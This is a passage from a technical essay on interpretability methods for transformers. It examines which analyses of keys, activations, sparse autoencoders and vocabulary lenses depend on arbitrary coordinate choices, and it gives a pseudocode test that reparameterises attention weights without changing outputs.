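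This argument fails for AdamW, the optimizer usually used to train language models. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, and separately adds Adam's update. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's own scale, so the terms containing G no longer cancel. The updates can therefore create new imbalance while weight decay removes existing imbalance.

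Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, trained their baseline model for 60,000 steps with weight decay λ = 0.1, while the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006. If we ignore the short warm-up, the decay alone would shrink the initial imbalance to about 2% of its size. Whether the final weights are balanced then depends on how much imbalance Adam's updates add.

Karbevski and Mijoski say that weight decay "partly" resolves the freedom by favouring one representative of each set of equivalent weights. They don't measure how close their models come to that representative. If trained models are close to balance, this could help explain why KeyDiff works with cosines between stored keys. Those cosines would then also approximate a quantity the analyst could compute exactly.

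### Fixing the coordinates on purpose

A designer can also remove the freedom before training begins. Karbevski and Mijoski trained GPT-style models in which every layer's full query matrix is the identity. Each head's queries are then a slice of the normalised stream vector. The first head gets coordinates 1 to 64, the next gets 65 to 128, and so on.

A model without W_Q, with 117 million parameters, reached a validation loss of 2.944, the same as a standard model with 124 million. Standard models reduced to about 117 million parameters reached 2.955 and 2.956. Moving the parameters saved by removing W_Q into the MLP layers lowered the loss to 2.929. However, the models without W_Q used learning rates about three to four times higher than the usual value, which the baselines kept, and Karbevski and Mijoski leave tests with several seeds to future work. The comparison therefore shows that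 models without W_Q train well, but is weaker evidence that they train better than standard models.

Setting every W_Q to the identity can also restrict what the model can compute, because the same change of basis has to work for every layer. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that the model can still compute the same functions with this change made in all layers, but only for networks without normalisation that also either drop the skip connection around the MLP or share their weights between layers.

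An identity query matrix doesn't make the cosines between keys gauge invariant either, because the normalization before the attention layer still has a gain for each coordinate. If we triple one of these gains, the matching coordinate of one head's queries triples too. We can compensate for the larger query coordinate by dividing the same coordinate of that head's keys by 3, and for the larger input to the layer's key and value matrices by dividing the columns that multiply it by 3. W_Q is still the identity and every output is the same, but the cosines between that head's keys have changed.

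Fixing the gains at 1 as well would allow only rotations and reflections within each head's slice, so cosines between keys would be gauge invariant. Query-key normalisation changes the standard design less and has a similar effect, provided that the analyst uses the keys from before the norm.

### From one model to a training procedure

A quantity that differs between equivalent weight files fails Yao and colleagues' test, but a training procedure may still produce it consistently. An analyst who wants to rely on stored coordinates therefore has to make a claim about training, such as "AdamW, with this initialisation and architecture, produces keys with this geometry". A single trained model is only one observation of that, so the evidence has to come from several models trained with different seeds.

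Kaul and colleagues found large coordinates in the GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek families, as well as in their own Adam-trained models, and could make them appear or disappear by changing the training. Which coordinates are large can't be stable from one training run to another, because Adam and the usual initialisation treat all orderings of the coordinates alike.

Dar and colleagues compared two BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and found that the layers matched only after projection onto the vocabulary. Training had therefore not picked the same coordinates in both runs.

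Cosines are harder to judge, because they could be stable even when individual coordinates aren't. If training always led to balanced weights and the same W_QK, the cosine between the keys of two given stream vectors would be the same in every run. Singh's experiment counts against W_QK always being the same. Changing only the basis in which the heads started, with the same initial function and data, changed W_QK by 56%. Those were small models trained on modular addition, however, and copies fine-tuned from GPT-2 small's public weights stayed close enough that averaging their weights didn't raise the loss. The divergence may therefore happen mostly early in training, which is also when a model trained from a new seed would diverge.

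## How can one test whether a result depends on the coordinates?

A researcher can mark on paper every step of the analysis that uses an inner product, or rewrite the model's weights without changing its outputs and run the analysis again. Marking the steps explains why a result depends on the coordinates, but it's easy to overlook one. Rerunning the analysis catches the effect of an overlooked step but doesn't show which step is responsible.

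### The check on paper

The first step is to specify exactly where in the model the vectors are read. "The keys in layer 10" is too vague if the model normalises its keys, because the permitted changes of basis differ before and after the norm's gains are applied.

One can then write down which space each object belongs to. A quick way to find out is to suppose that every activation at the reading point doubles while the outputs stay the same. Vectors double, dual vectors halve, and pairings of the two don't change. This is like checking the units in a physics formula. For example, adding probe weights β to an activation h gives a sum h + β that becomes 2h + β/2, which shows that it mixes a vector with a dual vector.

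The next step is to mark each operation that needs an inner product. Norms, cosines, principal components and squared errors are easy to spot, but random baselines are harder. Yao and colleagues discuss an analysis that compares singular vectors of different heads by cosine and judges the result against random unit vectors in the head's space. Stretching the head's coordinates changes both the cosines and which vectors have length 1, so the baseline needs an inner product too.

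Transposes need the most care because they appear both in pairings such as u^T h and in products such as h_1^T h_2, which need an inner product. For a Jacobian J from an earlier layer to a later one, J^T maps dual vectors at the later layer to dual vectors at the earlier one. Backpropagation applies J^T to gradients in this way, without needing an inner product.

Trouble starts when an analyst uses J^T to carry an *activation* backwards. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) points out that J^T does not undo J, except in special cases where every nonzero singular value of J is 1. The version of J^T that takes vectors to vectors is

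G_1^-1 J^T G_2,

where G_1 and G_2 are the inner products at the earlier and later layers. G_2 turns the vector into a dual vector, J^T carries it back, and G_1^-1 turns the result into a vector again. Using J^T alone sets both inner products to the identity.

Knowing which space a result lies in isn't enough to tell whether it depends on the coordinates, because the procedure that produced it may have used an inner product. A difference in means and a leading principal component are both directions in V, but only finding the principal component requires an inner product, to determine which direction has the most variance.

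### The check by computation

The computation extends the method that Cain used on small networks, inserting a matrix and cancelling it in the next weights. For the queries and keys of one attention head, it looks like this:

```
# W_Q and W_K have d_h rows. b_Q and b_K are the biases, if any.

draw(kappa, rope):
    n = d_h / 2 if rope, else d_h
    s = n random factors kappa^r, with r uniform between 0 and 1
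    s[1] = 1;  s[2] = kappa            # condition number = kappa

    if not rope:
        U, V = two random orthogonal d_h x d_h matrices
        L = U diag(1/s) V^T
        K = U diag(s) V^T
    else:
        L, K = zero matrices
        for each rotary plane j:
            R = 2 x 2 rotation by a random angle
            block j of L = R / s[j]
            block j of K = R * s[j]
    return L, K                        # K = inverse transpose of L

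old_logits = run(model, prompts)
L, K = draw(kappa, rope)
W_Q = L W_Q;   b_Q = L b_Q
W_K = K W_K;   b_K = K b_K
new_logits = run(model, prompts)
check that new_logits = old_logits up to rounding error
rerun the whole analysis and compare
```

If several query heads share a key head, they must all use the same L. The two cases differ because RoPE allows only a rotation and a scaling of each rotary plane, as derived earlier. Some implementations form each plane from neighbouring coordinates, and others from coordinates j and j + d_h/2.

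Comparing the logits catches mistakes such as a wrong pairing, a forgotten bias or an overlooked query-key norm. The logits can also differ because of rounding error, which depends on the model and on κ. To tell the two apart, one can repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic, which shrinks rounding error by many orders of magnitude but leaves the discrepancy from a mistake in the transformation about the same size.

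The choice of transformations matters as much as the check on the logits. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* multiplies queries and keys by the same matrix, which preserves the logits only if the matrix is a rotation or reflection. These transformations also preserve every cosine between keys, so a test limited to them would miss that the cosines depend on the coordinates. To detect this, the test has to multiply the keys by a matrix that stretches them unevenly, and the queries by the inverse transpose of that matrix.

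The stretch factors in the pseudocode run from 1 to κ for a similar reason. If they were spread evenly around 1, from 1/√κ to √κ, their product could be exactly 1, and the test would miss a statistic that depends only on volume, such as the determinant of the keys' covariance matrix.

A good first test uses κ = 1, which gives a pure rotation in plain attention. If the result changes under this rotation, it depends on individual coordinates, as kurtosis does. If it changes only for larger κ, it probably depends on lengths or angles. The size of the change means little by itself, because it depends on the analyst's choice of κ.

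For a smooth statistic, such as a cosine, a few random draws nearly always reveal a dependence. A discrete result, such as which token a cache discards, can stay the same over a range of transformations and then jump, so testing it requires many draws and several values of κ. In both cases the researcher has to rerun the whole analysis, including fitting any probes and choosing any components. If the researcher transforms the old probe instead of refitting it, the test can't detect a dependence on an inner product used in the fitting.

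The same test works elsewhere in the network. For values, one can multiply W_V by a random invertible matrix M and W_O by M^-1. For an RMSNorm residual stream with untied embeddings, one can absorb the gains into the next weights, then apply the same random rotation to everything that reads from or writes to the stream. If the analysis uses single logits, one can also add the same random vector to every row of the unembedding.

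### Which quantities survive which changes

Yao and colleagues have checked many common quantities mathematically against three groups of changes to the activations. Affine maps, h' = Ah + t, allow any invertible A and any shift t. Similarities restrict A to a rotation or reflection times a single scale factor, and isometries also remove the scale factor. The table gives the largest group that leaves each quantity unchanged. A subspace counts as unchanged if it moves along with the activations.

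| Changes allowed | Quantities that survive |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | Rank and span of centred activations; whether one subspace contains another; the dimension of their intersection; CCA |
| Similarities | Cosines between directions; principal angles; leading principal subspace; participation ratio; rank with a relative cutoff; intrinsic dimension estimated from distances between neighbours; linear CKA; nearest-neighbour agreement |
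| Isometries | Lengths and distances; size of an intervention; rank with an absolute cutoff; distance between two sets of activations after the best rotation; squared reconstruction error |
| Reordering and sign flips of a sparse autoencoder's codes | A sparsity penalty on each code |

Which rows of the table are safe depends on the changes that the architecture allows at the reading point. In an RMSNorm stream, those are rotations, reflections and an overall scale, so everything in the first two rows is safe. For keys in plain attention, only the first row is safe. The cosines in the second row are between directions, such as differences between activations, which a shift does not change. A shift does change cosines between the activations themselves, and this matters in LayerNorm models and for keys in plain attention.

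Any analysis can pass a test like this if the researcher allows few enough changes of coordinates. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the largest group of changes under which a claim still holds. The group must also include every change that the architecture allows, so a researcher can't justify using cosines between keys by considering only isometries.

### Analyses with several steps

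Most analyses combine several of these quantities. Suppose a researcher estimates a direction as a difference in means, compares it with other directions by cosine, and then sets its strength by its length. The first step survives any affine map, the second survives similarities, and the third survives only isometries. By Yao and colleagues' rule, the most restrictive step limits the whole analysis. The researcher can therefore claim only that this analysis survives isometries, unless they show that the combination survives a wider class of maps than its most restrictive step.

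A step in an analysis can depend on the coordinates even when the final result does not. Yao and colleagues give the example of centring. A shift changes the cosines between raw activations, but it has no effect if the analysis subtracts the mean first. Whitening removes more of the dependence. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the cosines between all raw activations, but every invertible affine map preserves them if the activations are whitened first. The computational test should therefore cover the whole analysis, because testing each step separately could wrongly reject one whose result does not depend on the coordinates.

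The order of the steps matters too. In SVCCA, for example, the first step introduces a dependence on an inner product, and the final CCA step can't remove it.

A similar problem arises when one vector is used in two ways. Yao and colleagues object that Arditi and others' study of refusal cites two experiments as evidence for a single refusal direction, although one added a difference in means to activations at its original length and the other used only its direction, projecting it out. Doubling the vector would double the first edit and leave the second unchanged. This matters less for the refusal study's main claim than the objection suggests, because both experiments concern the same line through the origin. But only the adding experiment gives evidence about how far to move along that line.

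### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder computes a list of codes a = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), where φ is a nonlinear function that sets most codes to zero. It then reconstructs the activation as ĥ = Da + b_dec, where the columns of D are the learned feature directions. As Yao and colleagues show, a trained autoencoder can follow the activations through any affine change h' = Ah + t. The new weights are

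W_enc' = W_enc A^-1 and D' = AD,

and the new biases are b_enc' = b_enc − W_enc A^-1 t and b_dec' = A b_dec + t. The codes stay exactly the same, and the reconstruction becomes Aĥ + t.

The training loss does not stay the same. The reconstruction error becomes A(h − ĥ), so its squared length is

(h − ĥ)^T A^T A (h − ĥ),

which equals the original for every error only if A is orthogonal. Training a new autoencoder in the new coordinates can therefore produce different features.

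For example, suppose an autoencoder has room for only one of two features. Each is active on one token in ten. The first adds (2, 0) to the activation, and the second adds (0, 1). Leaving out the first feature raises the average squared error by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and leaving out the second raises it by 0.1, so training keeps the first. If we triple the second coordinate, leaving out the second feature raises the error by 0.9, so training keeps the second. This could happen to an autoencoder trained on a head's values, but not to one trained on an RMSNorm residual stream.

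The sparsity penalty restricts the choice of basis for the codes, not for the activations. Replacing the dictionary D by DB and the codes a by B^-1 a leaves the reconstruction unchanged for any invertible B, but it usually makes the codes less sparse. A penalty applied to each code separately is unchanged only by reordering the codes or flipping their signs, so it favours particular axes in the space of codes without requiring an inner product on the activations.

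Even where the squared error is gauge invariant, it may not measure how much an error changes the model's prediction. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, call this an "objective-metric mismatch". Autoencoders minimise Euclidean error, but the effect of an error on the prediction depends on the pullback Fisher metric. They cite earlier work in which replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised a model's loss several times more than a random change of the same length did. If Euclidean length determined the effect on the prediction, the two changes would have raised the loss by similar amounts.

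Zaher and colleagues test whether the shape of the activations predicts how fast an autoencoder's error falls as its number of features grows, using 844 autoencoders that cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They measure both the shape and the error in Euclidean terms and don't compute the Fisher metric, so their results don't show how much the mismatch matters.

One could weight the error by the average pullback metric, which makes the loss independent of the basis. But the metric's approximation holds only for small changes, and reconstruction errors are often too large for it. The weighted loss would also give almost no weight to features that hardly affect the prediction. A researcher who cares only about the output could instead train on the KL divergence caused by substituting the reconstruction, which needs no inner product.

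### Reading middle layers through the vocabulary

The logit lens turns a middle-layer activation h_ℓ into a list of likely tokens by applying the final norm and the unembedding to it directly. *U-Space* (2026) explains that this treats the remaining layers as the identity map.

The computational test doesn't detect a problem with u^T h_ℓ, because the skip connections force every layer to share one change of basis, making this a legitimate pairing whose value stays the same. But a model can still use one direction for "Paris" in layer 10 and a different one at the end, with both written in the same coordinates. A readout can therefore be gauge invariant and still be meaningless. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports earlier findings that the covariance of activations differs more between layers that are further apart, and that the logit lens fails entirely on some models,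 including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens, which that work introduced, learns an affine map for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use derivatives instead. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the Jacobian of the final stream vector with respect to h_ℓ and averages it over 1,000 prompts, over token positions, and over the effects on the same and later positions. If J_ℓ is this average, the readout is

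softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The logit lens is the special case J_ℓ = I.

Multiplying by J_ℓ^T carries the unembedding vector u_t for token t back to the middle layer ℓ, giving v_t = J_ℓ^T u_t. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the same formula, but first folds the linear parts of the final norm, such as its gains, into u_t. If the basis changes by A at layer ℓ and by B at the end, J_ℓ becomes BJ_ℓA^-1 and u_t becomes B^-T u_t, so v_t becomes A^-T v_t. It is therefore a dual vector at layer ℓ, and the pairing v_t^T h_ℓ would stay the same even if each layer had its own coordinates, which is not guaranteed for the logit lens.

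A map fitted by least squares also passes this test, so the argument doesn't show that a Jacobian is better than a fitted map. Least-squares regression from h_ℓ to the final activation uses the matrix CΣ_ℓ^-1, where C is the covariance between the two activations and Σ_ℓ is the covariance of h_ℓ. When the coordinates change, this matrix becomes B(CΣ_ℓ^-1)A^-1, following the same rule as the Jacobian.

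The case for the Jacobian over regression is that a derivative measures only the effect of slightly more of a concept, whereas regression also picks up whatever later layers usually compute from that concept. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, makes this argument, and it fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step.

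*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26, while "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24.

Correcting for the change in representation between layers may explain only a small part of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. The review points out that J-lens variants limited to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Most of the measured gain came from including effects on later tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at the readouts directly, however, they found the single-token version better in earlier layers, so the correction may still help there.

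Reading tokens from the J-lens needs no inner product beyond the one in the final norm, but several other uses of v_t do:

- **Cosine scores** between h_ℓ and v_t divide a pairing by a length in V and a length in V*.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of v_t to the activation, which treats a dual vector as a vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* calls v_t the steepest steering direction. This is true for the dot product, but for another inner product G the steepest direction is G^-1 v_t.
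- **Swapping** two concepts s and t uses the pseudo-inverse of the matrix with columns v_s and v_t to find how much of each column the activation contains, then exchanges the two amounts. This exchanges the two pairings exactly only if v_s and v_t have the same length, or if both amounts are zero.
- **The J-space part** of an activation is the nearest point that a few J-lens vectors can reach with nonnegative weights, so it depends on how we measure distance.

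In a normalised stream, the dot product gives all of these a consistent meaning, apart from the overall scale, but another inner product could give different answers. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space part of a typical concept vector accounts for only 6% to 7% of its variance. When they swapped concepts using only this part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the rest of the vector. The percentage of variance, which describes length under the dot product, was a poor guide here to how much each part affected the answer.

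### Comparing a pattern vector with token embeddings

In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick tries to identify the tokens that an attention head responds to. For a word with embedding x, he computes the pattern vector p = W_QK^T x and lists the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine with p. For one head in the first layer of BERT, the list for "drive" began with "disk", "disc", "leaf", "flash" and "club".

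The pattern vector p = W_QK^T x is a dual vector. Applied to a token embedding e, it gives the attention score p^T e = x^T W_QK e, ignoring position, biases and normalisation. Computing this score doesn't require choosing an inner product. Cosine similarity divides the score by |p| and |e|. Dividing by |p| doesn't change how the tokens rank, because |p| is the same for all of them, but dividing by |e| can.

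Suppose p = (1, 1) and two tokens have embeddings (2, 0) and (1, 1). Both embeddings have a dot product of 2 with p, but their cosines with p are about 0.71 and 1, so the second token ranks first by cosine. If we triple the second coordinate of every embedding, p must become (1, 1/3) to keep both dot products at 2. The cosines are now about 0.95 and 0.60, so the first token ranks first.

McCormick's code includes both measures, with a comment that cosine "is what seems to work" and a guess that the vectors need normalising. The reason may be that BERT passes the sum of the token, position and segment embeddings through a LayerNorm before the first head, so a longer token embedding doesn't get a proportionally higher score. Dividing by |e| roughly imitates the LayerNorm. Applying the LayerNorm itself, with its gains and bias, to every embedding and then taking the dot product with a pattern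 vector computed from the normalised x would be more accurate. This gives the score that the head would assign each token if position and segment were ignored, and the only inner product it uses is the one in the model's own LayerNorm.

For GPT-2, McCormick applies the model's *final* LayerNorm to the pattern vector before taking cosines. That norm is meant for stream vectors, but the pattern vector is a dual vector. This step also fails the computational test. If we store the unembedding separately from the embedding, we can double one of the final norm's gains and the matching entry of its bias, and halve the matching column of the unembedding. This leaves every attention score and prediction the same, but it changes the pattern vector's cosines and can change the list of tokens that the head appears to attend to.
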